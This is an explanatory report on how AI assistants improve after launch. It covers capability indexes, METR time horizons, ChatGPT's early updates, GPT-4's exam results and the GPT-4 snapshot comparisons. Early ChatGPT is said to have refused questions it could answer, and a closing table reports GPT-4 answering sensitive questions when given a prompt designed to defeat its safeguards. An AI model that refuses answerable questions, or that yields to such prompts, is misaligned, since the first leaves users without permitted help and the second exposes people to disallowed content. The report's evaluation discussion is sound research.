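# How fast AI assistants improve in the months after launch, and what drives the gains

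## What counts as a gain after launch, and how it is measured

Chat-based AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks described in ordinary language. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the first to reach a mass audience, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are its best-known rivals. All three have changed since launch. Developers retrain their assistants, connect them to search engines and other tools, let them compute for longer on hard questions, and replace the underlying model. Users don't see these changes, only that the answers have got better or occasionally worse.

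Knowing the cause of a gain helps predict what comes next, because a developer can add a tool fairly cheaply, while a larger network needs a new and far more expensive training run. The size of the gain also matters, and it is harder to measure than version numbers make it seem.

### How developers build an assistant

An AI assistant is built on a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, the developer runs an enormous body of text and code through the network and adjusts the weights so that it better predicts what comes next. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but does not reliably give helpful answers. Given a question, it may produce four more questions, because questions in its training text often came in lists.

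Post-training covers all training of the weights after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good answers and adjusts the weights to make similar answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and the training process shifts the weights towards the attempts that score well. The score can come from human raters, from a second network trained to imitate their preferences, or from a simple check such as whether code passes its tests. Developers also use reinforcement learning to make reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counts OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, released in September 2024, as the first reasoning models.

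The harness is the software around the finished network that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. A language model only produces text, so when it writes a request to run a program or search the web, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model continues from. Inference compute is the computation used while the model answers, rather than during training. A developer can increase it by letting the model work longer, or by having it try a problem several times and pick one answer.

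### Four ways an assistant gets better

A snapshot is one dated, fixed version of a model, and an update is a new snapshot under an old name. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024 and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 are two snapshots with different weights. This complicates research because the developer can often change which snapshot a model name refers to. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), which places 733 model versions on one scale, assumes that a version's capability never changes, so it treats a name that refers to new weights as a separate version.

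A successor is released under a new name or number. It may have a new base model or the old one with more post-training, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

Tools and more inference compute can improve an assistant without changing its weights. For example, a model that fails at long multiplication on its own may get it right if it can run code. Researchers sometimes express such a benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement.

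Finally, users get better results in month six than in month one, even if the developer changes nothing, because they learn which instructions work, how much background to supply and which jobs not to give the assistant. Professional testers do some of this learning quickly, before they score a model. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a reference page from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, explains that staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix spurious failures before running the real test. A benchmark score therefore already reflects some of the skill that ordinary users have yet to acquire.

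Only updates and successors change the weights. A launch often combines new weights with new tools and a higher limit on inference compute, so comparing products before and after it reveals little about what caused a gain unless the tester holds the other parts constant.

### Launch dates and finishing dates

Most timelines of AI progress use release dates because those are public. But a developer may spend months testing a trained model and preparing to serve it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. METR sometimes tests models before they are public and withholds its figures until the models are released.

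The delay between finishing a model and launching it distorts the measured rate of improvement only if it varies from model to model. Suppose a developer launches one model in January, a month after finishing it, and the next in May, four months after finishing it. The launches are four months apart but the finishing dates are only one month apart, so the monthly rate calculated from launch dates is a quarter of the rate calculated from finishing dates. Finishing dates don't show how long the work took either, because developers work on several models in parallel and may have started the second long before finishing the first.

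*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) extends the point with a thought experiment in which one company holds a model far ahead of everyone else's. The company can release the model in a single step on 1 January 2027, or divide the same advance into a hundred small releases before that date. On a scale that only ranks models, the single step looks like a slowdown and the hundred releases look like an unprecedented burst of progress, although the world ends up with the same best model. Counting launches per year has the same defect.

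Even public release dates can be unreliable. Epoch AI's table gives the snapshot labelled GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023) a release date of 25 January 2024. That discrepancy hardly matters for a trend over several years, but it would invalidate a calculated rate of improvement for an update released three months after its predecessor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The usual way to compare two models is to give both the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. But as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out, most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, and many pairs of models never took the same one. Their remedy, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), puts models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the score it expects from model *m* on benchmark *b*:

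$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's ability (its ECI), $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. For a single question, one can read the result as the chance of a correct answer. The expected score is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and it rises towards 100% as ability increases beyond that point.

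The slope greatly affects how large a gain looks. Epoch AI's example compares WeirdML, a test of machine-learning coding on odd datasets, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A developer could therefore announce the same gain in ability as 20 percentage points or as 47.

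The index can put benchmarks on a common scale because some models have been tested on more than one. Say model A scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a medium test, and model B scores 90% on the medium test and 50% on a hard one. If the tests have equal slopes, A's results give the difference in difficulty between the easy and medium tests, and B's give the difference between the medium and hard tests. Because both models took the medium test, their results also predict that B would score about 99% on the easy test, which it never took. The index estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so roughly four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current index uses 41 benchmarks and includes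 a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where a benchmark can still distinguish between models.

The equation does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Its predictions stay the same if you add ten to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the June 2024 snapshot) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix the Celsius scale. These two models therefore have no error bars, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

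Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties together, so a new result for one model can change a benchmark's estimated difficulty and the score of every other model that took it. Epoch AI warns that scores may move slightly even for models with no new data. The method has also changed. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* mentions an earlier frequentist procedure, whereas the general index now uses a Bayesian one.

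The shifts are large enough to matter for small gains. In the 2025 paper's raw units, GPT-4 (March 2023) scored 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. If that scale is converted so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is about 4.0 points, compared with 2.6 in Epoch AI's data of September 2026. The conversion is approximate, since the paper ran GPT-5 at its high setting and the index may not have, but about a third of the gain disappeared although neither model changed. Anyone computing a rate should take both scores from the same edition of the index.

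There are two more reasons to be cautious about small differences in ECI. Many scores come from outside sources that, as Ho and colleagues note, generally do not use the same harness (the software around the model) for every model, so the harness may account for some of the gap. A single number also hides specialisation. Claude models did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, so an update aimed purely at coding could be a large gain for programmers but barely change the overall score.

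Lewis's more basic objection is that the scale's equal spacing comes from the choice of a logistic curve, which the data do not require. Epoch AI's claim that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale depends on that choice. Lewis seems right about this, though he concedes that other reasonable curves would mostly change the finer details and leave the broad picture much the same. The choice of curve therefore matters less for comparisons across several years than for gains after launch, which are mostly finer details.

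### The time horizon

METR's measure swaps abstract points for human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, normally 50%. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the autumn of 2026, there were no usable times and an expert's figure had to serve, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the passes and failures:

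$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

This is the ECI equation with difficulty replaced by the logarithm of human time, $t$. The fit gives each model's time horizon, $h$, and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer, $\beta$.

If a model has a horizon of 60 minutes and a $\beta$ of 1, using natural logarithms, its odds of success are 60 divided by the task's length in minutes. A 15-minute task gives odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of success. A 60-minute task gives 50%, a two-hour task 33% and a four-hour task 20%. If the next snapshot has a horizon of 120 minutes and the same $\beta$, it achieves each of those success rates on tasks twice as long, a gain of one doubling. Real curves are shallower. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% reliability and roughly 70 minutes at 80%, imply a $\beta$ of about 0.6.

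The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can work unattended. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also chooses the harness to suit the model, sometimes using the developer's own product, so a horizon describes the model and harness together. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that o1 and o1-preview ran in a slightly modified harness.

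Near the top of the range, a model's estimated time horizon can fall when its results improve. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's stray failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. The change made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length. No task was longer than 30 hours, which left little data to constrain the curve at the long end. By May 2026, METR was labelling measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

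Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rises in the middle of the range, between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

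METR has revised the test as models became too capable for it. In January 2026 it enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated many models, with most new estimates falling within the old intervals (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the latest revision in November. It added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of these was to design an AI evaluation, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. As with the ECI, subtracting a figure on one version of the test from a figure on another is unsafe.

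### From two snapshots to a rate

On the ECI, the rate of improvement is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on 20 June 2024 and its update scored 134.3 on 22 October, a gain of 4.3 points in 124 days, or about one point a month. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the October snapshot runs from 129.9 to 138.7. The June snapshot is one of the scale's fixed points and has no interval, so the October interval gives the uncertainty on the whole gain, which ranges from slightly below zero to more than two points a month. The model is much more likely to have improved than not, but how fast it improved is close to unknown.

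When the changes are smaller, it is unclear even whether a model got better or worse. Google released three snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025, and they score 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8 in the same table.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro snapshots, 2025 | Change in ECI | Days | Implied points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March to 6 May | −1.6 | 36 | −16 |
| 6 May to 5 June | +2.8 | 30 | +34 |
| 31 March to 5 June | +1.2 | 66 | +7 |

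Depending on which pair of estimates is compared, the model appears to have got worse, improved very quickly or improved slightly. The 90% intervals are between 3.5 and 6.2 points wide, and all three contain the range from 144.1 to 145.8, so the estimates are also consistent with a model whose ability stayed at about 145 throughout.

Two models' scores can have overlapping intervals even when the newer model is better. GPT-5.4 scored 156.5 in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 seven weeks later. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the 90% interval for the 2.2-point gain would run from roughly −1 to +5. The real interval is likely narrower, because the errors probably are not independent: both scores depend on many of the same estimated benchmark difficulties, and shared errors cancel in the subtraction. Differences in inference compute also make it harder to measure a rate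 of improvement. GPT-5.4 Pro, a version that uses more inference compute, scored 158.6 on the day GPT-5.4 came out, which is nearly the same gain with no time elapsed. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro would therefore mix seven weeks of development with a change of setting.

Gains in time horizon are measured in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 with a horizon that METR now estimates at 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 followed 73 days later at 719 minutes. That is a 2.45-fold increase, or 1.3 doublings, which gives a doubling time of 56 days. But METR (2026) originally gave Opus 4.5 a 95% interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes, which contains both estimates. The choice of tasks matters as much. When METR dropped the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 431 minutes. If Opus 4.5's horizon stayed about the same without those tasks, the doubling time would be about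 130 days.

Some errors cancel when two models are compared. If METR's contractors were all twice as slow as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the ratio between two models would be unaffected. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* by carrying the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time across the full run of models moved by less than 10% in every variant. He could not test one exception. METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would compress the long end of the scale relative to the short end and stop the error from cancelling.

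## ChatGPT from November 2022 to the release of GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page on 30 November 2022, the model behind it was close to one that developers could already pay to use. OpenAI's launch post (2022) described ChatGPT as a fine-tuned version of a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, and as a sibling of InstructGPT, an earlier model for following written instructions. Liam Fedus, who worked on ChatGPT, said in MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that both came from the same language model. For ChatGPT, his team had added some conversational data and "tuned the training process a bit". AIwire (2022) instead called InstructGPT a fine-tuned GPT-3, which would allow for a larger difference in ability, but Fedus was in a better position to know.

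OpenAI post-trained ChatGPT in two stages. Human trainers first wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI fine-tuned the model on these and on InstructGPT's examples, which it had converted to dialogue. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to produce the scores for reinforcement learning. OpenAI had trained InstructGPT by the same method, and the main difference was the use of dialogue.

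ChatGPT also had a new, simpler web page. Before ChatGPT, people could try InstructGPT in OpenAI's "playground", which had controls for settings such as randomness and repetition, whereas ChatGPT just had a box to type in. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalls that it gained a million users in five days. It had 100 million by February 2023, according to a Planned Obsolescence post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper. They attribute the difference between InstructGPT and ChatGPT essentially to presentation, user experience and marketing.

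ChatGPT made the technology far more useful to people who would never have opened the playground, even though its model was probably only slightly more capable than the one before it. The launch post gives no benchmark scores for either model. OpenAI's staff had not expected a sensation. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it", and the company had shelved the chatbot that autumn before changing its mind.

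### The updates from December to February

OpenAI updated the model three times in the two months after launch. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the 15 December version was less likely to refuse to answer. The 9 January version was supposed to be better across a wide range of topics and more factual, and the 30 January version improved factuality and mathematics. The notes contain no scores or explanation of what OpenAI changed.

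Fewer refusals can make an assistant more useful without making it more able. OpenAI had acknowledged at launch that training a model to be cautious also makes it decline questions it could answer correctly. The claims about factuality and mathematics do concern ability, but journalists had little information to check them against. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Update Brings Improved Accuracy* (2023) noted that few details came with the 9 January version. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022), updated on 30 January, had no further information on that day's release either. A writer for Search Engine Journal tried the 30 January version and found its factual answers noticeably better but its handling of equations still far from perfect. One writer's informal impression is a weak basis for estimating a gain.

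The February changes were mostly about speed and capacity. On 9 February, OpenAI gave subscribers to its new paid plan, ChatGPT Plus, the option of a faster version called Turbo, and four days later made it their default. OpenAI also changed the free model to serve more people.

OpenAI measured some of this progress internally. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares three versions of ChatGPT with GPT-4 on nine factuality tests that the company designed to be difficult. The report says the GPT-3.5 models had been improving with continued iteration, but it gives a figure only for the step to GPT-4, which scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model.

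A second comparison in the report gives a rough idea of how much users valued the updates. OpenAI took 5,214 prompts from users and asked people to choose between two models' answers without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of prompts, but to GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 61.1%. If preferences work like chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings determines the odds of one beating the other, people would have preferred Turbo to the older GPT-3.5 about 60% of the time, and Turbo would have closed nearly half of the rating gap to GPT-4. This is only suggestive, because OpenAI does not say which snapshots it compared, and people reward style as well as correctness. In the launch post, OpenAI said that trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

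### How much better GPT-4 was

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 104 days after ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, only Plus subscribers got it. To show the improvement, OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 many exams written for people, using a standard ChatGPT snapshot for GPT-3.5. It had not trained GPT-4 specifically for the exams. Where it found exam questions in the training data, it also scored the exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores.

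| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| AP Calculus BC | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 43 of 150 | 87 of 150 |
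| LeetCode, hard programming problems | 0 of 45 | 3 of 45 |
| MMLU (multiple choice, 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |

The gains were large in law, calculus and biology, but scores on the essay-writing tests did not improve. Some comparisons were uneven. On GSM-8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, the score rose from 57.1% to 92.0%, but OpenAI had included part of the benchmark's training set in GPT-4's pre-training data and had prompted only GPT-4 to write out its working.

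GPT-4's bar exam result attracted the most attention. In December 2022, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had found that GPT-3.5 scored well above chance on the multiple-choice part but short of a pass, so a score in the top tenth three months later was surprising. Martínez (2024) argued in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the percentile was inflated. The exam's administrators publish no official percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. GPT-4's score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam, but most people who sit in February failed in July. On the July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile.

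To compare GPT-4 with first-time test-takers, Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, took the mean from official data and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. He estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on the essays, while GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd overall. He also reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays. Those researchers reject the lower percentile, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Martínez is more convincing about the comparison group, since people who have recently failed the exam are an odd standard for a top-tenth claim. Even by his estimates, GPT-4 scored about 60 percentile points higher than GPT-3.5.

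A gain also looks larger in percentiles when human scores are close together. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) found that GPT-4 answered 78% of questions correctly on a 2021 exam for trainee plastic surgeons, up from 51% for GPT-3.5. That gain moved the score from the 3rd percentile of 1,255 trainees to the 97th.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 126.2 (90% interval 120.8 to 130.1) and GPT-3.5 Turbo at 113.0 (105.1 to 117.6). If the errors are independent, the 13-point gap has a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 22 points. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot dates from June 2023, and Epoch AI's table has no score for the ChatGPT of November 2022. If the updates in between made GPT-3.5 more capable, the gap at ChatGPT's launch was wider than 13 points.

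### GPT-4 was older than ChatGPT

OpenAI had most of the improvement in hand before ChatGPT came out. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it the same month, according to the safety document appended to the GPT-4 technical report. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT in November on its older model. It is therefore misleading to annualize the 13-point gain over the 104 days between the two releases, which would give about 46 points a year, over three times the pace that Epoch AI measures for the best models since September 2024.

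"Finished training" must mean pre-training here, because post-training continued until shortly before the release. Post-training during those months could in principle have produced the exam results, so OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of the exams to both the base model and the post-trained one. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, though scores on individual exams changed considerably in both directions (chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%). The essays are harder to compare, because writing one on request already draws on post-training. The biology olympiad score in the table came from a GPT-4 snapshot dated 16 December 2022, 16 days after ChatGPT's release.

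GPT-3.5 finished training in early 2022 and GPT-4 in August, perhaps five to seven months later, which still gives a rate of more than 20 points a year. GPT-3, released in 2020, is a fairer starting point because GPT-3.5 was an updated version of it. The advance looks much less abrupt over that longer period. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4's time horizon was 36 times GPT-3's, or about five doublings, and finds this consistent with the longer-term trend.

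GPT-4 did improve in other ways during the seven months between training and release. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but post-training produced a large improvement. OpenAI also reports that the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for disallowed content. However, the base model's confidence in an answer had closely matched its chance of being right, and post-training made that match much worse.

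### Scale and schlep

Cotra and Piper attribute the progress of language models to what they call scale and "schlep". Scale means training larger models on more data with more computation, and doing so more efficiently. Schlep is the tedious work of turning a model into something people can use: fine-tuning it, finding good prompts, connecting it to tools and building a product around it. In their view, scale has been by far the biggest factor, but the two reinforce each other. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step helps only if the model is large enough, and it helps larger models more.

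ChatGPT's launch is a good example of schlep, and its success shows how much that work can matter to the public even when the underlying model hardly changes. GPT-4's exam results are a counterexample, since the model already had the ability after pre-training. Tools played no part in either case, because OpenAI only announced plugins, including web browsing and a code interpreter, nine days after GPT-4.

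It is harder to confirm that GPT-4's advantage came from its size. Cotra and Piper state that GPT-4 is bigger than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI's report withholds the model's size, its training computation, its data and its training method. The best evidence in the report is a prediction. OpenAI trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and fitted this curve to their results:

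$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and $C$ is the computation used in training. The constant $c$ is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove, and $b$ is negative, so the rest shrinks as computation grows. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used the curve to accurately predict the model's final loss on OpenAI's own code.

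So more computation reliably improved models that OpenAI trained in this way. That does not explain the gap to GPT-3.5, because the data and the training method may also have changed between the two models. Cotra and Piper's definition partly avoids this problem by counting more efficient training as scale. This makes their claim easier to defend but less useful for forecasting, because budgeting for a better method is very different from budgeting for a bigger computing bill.

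### Whether users' conversations helped

ChatGPT also gave OpenAI a stream of conversations with the general public, which it had lacked before. The launch post asked users to report bad answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback. OpenAI's product page for the new model, *GPT-4* (2023), lists feedback from ChatGPT users among the material used to improve the model.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes two ways OpenAI used data from users. To reduce false statements, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue and used them, along with further comparisons, to train the network that scores answers in reinforcement learning. To teach GPT-4 which requests to refuse, it took its main set of prompts from what users had sent, with their consent, and added prompts from hired testers and prompts written by its own models.

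Reports from ChatGPT users cannot account for GPT-4's exam results, because its pre-training ended three months before the first ChatGPT conversation. They may have made it more truthful. OpenAI credits its measures against false statements with raising accuracy on tests such as TruthfulQA from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. But those measures also included comparisons that GPT-4 generated by checking and rewriting its own answers, and OpenAI published no result for a model trained without the users' reports.

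## GPT-4's updates in 2023: fine-tuning a model already released

On 13 June 2023, three months after GPT-4's launch, OpenAI released a new snapshot under the same name. The two snapshots appear to share a base model, so any difference between them should come from post-training. Comparing them is a rare opportunity to see what further training adds to a released model. METR found that post-training had made GPT-4 far better at carrying out tasks with tools, but a team from Stanford and Berkeley found that the June snapshot did no better than chance at recognising prime numbers, which the March snapshot had mostly got right.

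### METR's experiment

In March 2024 METR published a case study of how much more capable a model might become after a safety test if its developer, or someone who stole the weights, improved it. METR put together 195 tasks in 12 families. Question answering and reasoning accounted for 61% of the scoring weight, including hard science questions with web access and rough numerical estimates without it. Coding and computer systems tasks, such as repairing a broken server, accounted for another 36%, and cybersecurity and machine learning made up the rest.

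Each model worked as an agent, choosing an action, such as running a command, and seeing the result before choosing the next. It could use up to 500,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needs. Success rates had levelled off by then, so a higher limit would probably not have helped.

METR built four harnesses of increasing complexity. The first gave the model a short prompt and let it run Bash commands and Python code. The second used OpenAI's chat format and its syntax for calling tools. The third added web browsing, file editing, vision and tools for structured reasoning. The fourth had the model propose eight actions at each step and took the one rated highest by a second network, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings.

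| Model | Harness | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model | Basic | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Fourth | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 25 percentage points (METR gives 26, presumably from unrounded scores). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the fourth harness had a comparable effect. METR's own work on the harness added only 8 more points, a gain that was not statistically significant. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for that gain is roughly −0.5 to 16.5 points, so the work may have had no effect or a substantial one.

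The 25-point rise covers about ten months of post-training, seven between the end of pre-training and the launch and three after it, so it does not measure the gain after launch alone. METR also ran the March snapshot in the basic harness, but it shows the result only as a point on a plot, without a figure. It describes the line through the three models as showing improvements from successive versions, which suggests that the June snapshot beat the March one.

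### How far to trust the 25 points

METR lists several reasons why its estimates might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty it expected to be informative for these agents, and it kept some task families only if an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. Selecting tasks this way exaggerates differences between models of this generation. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a weak prompt can hide much of what a base model can do.

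More recent work suggests the last point matters. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) tested two Chinese models on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, giving the base versions a harness designed for them. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 34% of the tasks before post-training and 49% after, and MiMo-V2.5 went from 38% to 74%. The trained versions scored 1.4 and 2 times as high as the base models, compared with six times as high for GPT-4. The comparison is loose, since the trained versions ran in a different harness, and base models from 2026 may have seen many more examples of agents at work during pre-training.

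Qwen's base model often edited and tested code but was poor at recovering from mistakes and finishing the job, while MiMo's tended to keep exploring the files without starting to edit. So Qwen's model, at least, already took most of the steps before post-training, and the training made it carry them out more reliably.

METR's estimates might also be too low. Its tasks were not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have done less to train GPT-4 for dangerous tasks, which would leave more room for easy improvement on them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which allowed training on examples but not reinforcement learning, and which probably adjusted only a small part of the network. METR also had not tried some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations of agent tasks. And because it developed its harnesses mainly for GPT-4, it may have underestimated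 GPT-3.5 Turbo. The improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 would then be smaller than it looked, and the gains from post-training would be larger by comparison.

The weak prompt for the base model inflates the 25-point gain from OpenAI's post-training, and limits on fine-tuning and technique kept the further gain by outsiders to 8 points. The real difference between the two gains is therefore probably smaller.

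### The prime-number dispute

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June snapshots on the same prompts across a range of tasks. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). The paper seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, which OpenAI denied.

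In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore get full marks, and one that always answers "composite" would get zero. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In their view, neither snapshot could do the task, and OpenAI's fine-tuning had only changed the model's usual answer.

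Chen and colleagues then revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June figure supports the objection, because the June snapshot classified nearly every number as composite, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 50% on a balanced test.

The March figure may not reflect real skill. Narayanan and Kapoor had used only composites with no factor below 30, whereas the revised test drew them at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000. About two-thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A model that checked only the last digit and called everything else prime would score about 84%. The paper's printed examples don't settle whether the March snapshot had more skill than that. It correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, which can be ruled out by their last digits, but wrongly called 4323 prime, although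 it is divisible by 3.

A second mathematics task in the same paper is better evidence, because no fixed guess would do well on it. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the happy numbers in each of 500 short intervals. When the prompt asked it to work step by step, its accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that request, its accuracy rose from 27.0% to 32.0%.

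The March and June snapshots were about equally accurate when they answered without showing their working. Writing out its working raised the March snapshot's score by 57 points, but the June snapshot gained only 3 because it had mostly stopped doing so, even when asked. The average answer shrank from 2,163 characters in March to 10 in June. This fits fairly well with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour. They argue that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, while fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them. The result fits less well with their claim that the models were only guessing, at least on this task, where the March snapshot's working clearly helped.

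As they acknowledge, the distinction does little to help users whose prompts have stopped working. Some of the skill that users gain in the months after a launch is knowledge of how one snapshot behaves, and an update can make that knowledge immediately useless.

### When the same change counts as a gain or a loss

The other results in the paper are just as uneven.

| GPT-4 on | March 2023 | June 2023 |
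|---|---|---|
| Easy coding problems, output run as given | 52% | 10% |
| The same, with non-code text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions that require searching Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion-poll questions it agreed to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Sensitive questions it answered | 21% | 5% |
| The same, with a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards | 78% | 31% |

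OpenAI probably wanted the changes in the last two rows, since the model was not supposed to answer those questions directly. On the medical questions, the score fell by 4 points, but 12.2% of the answers changed, so the update corrected some mistakes and introduced others.

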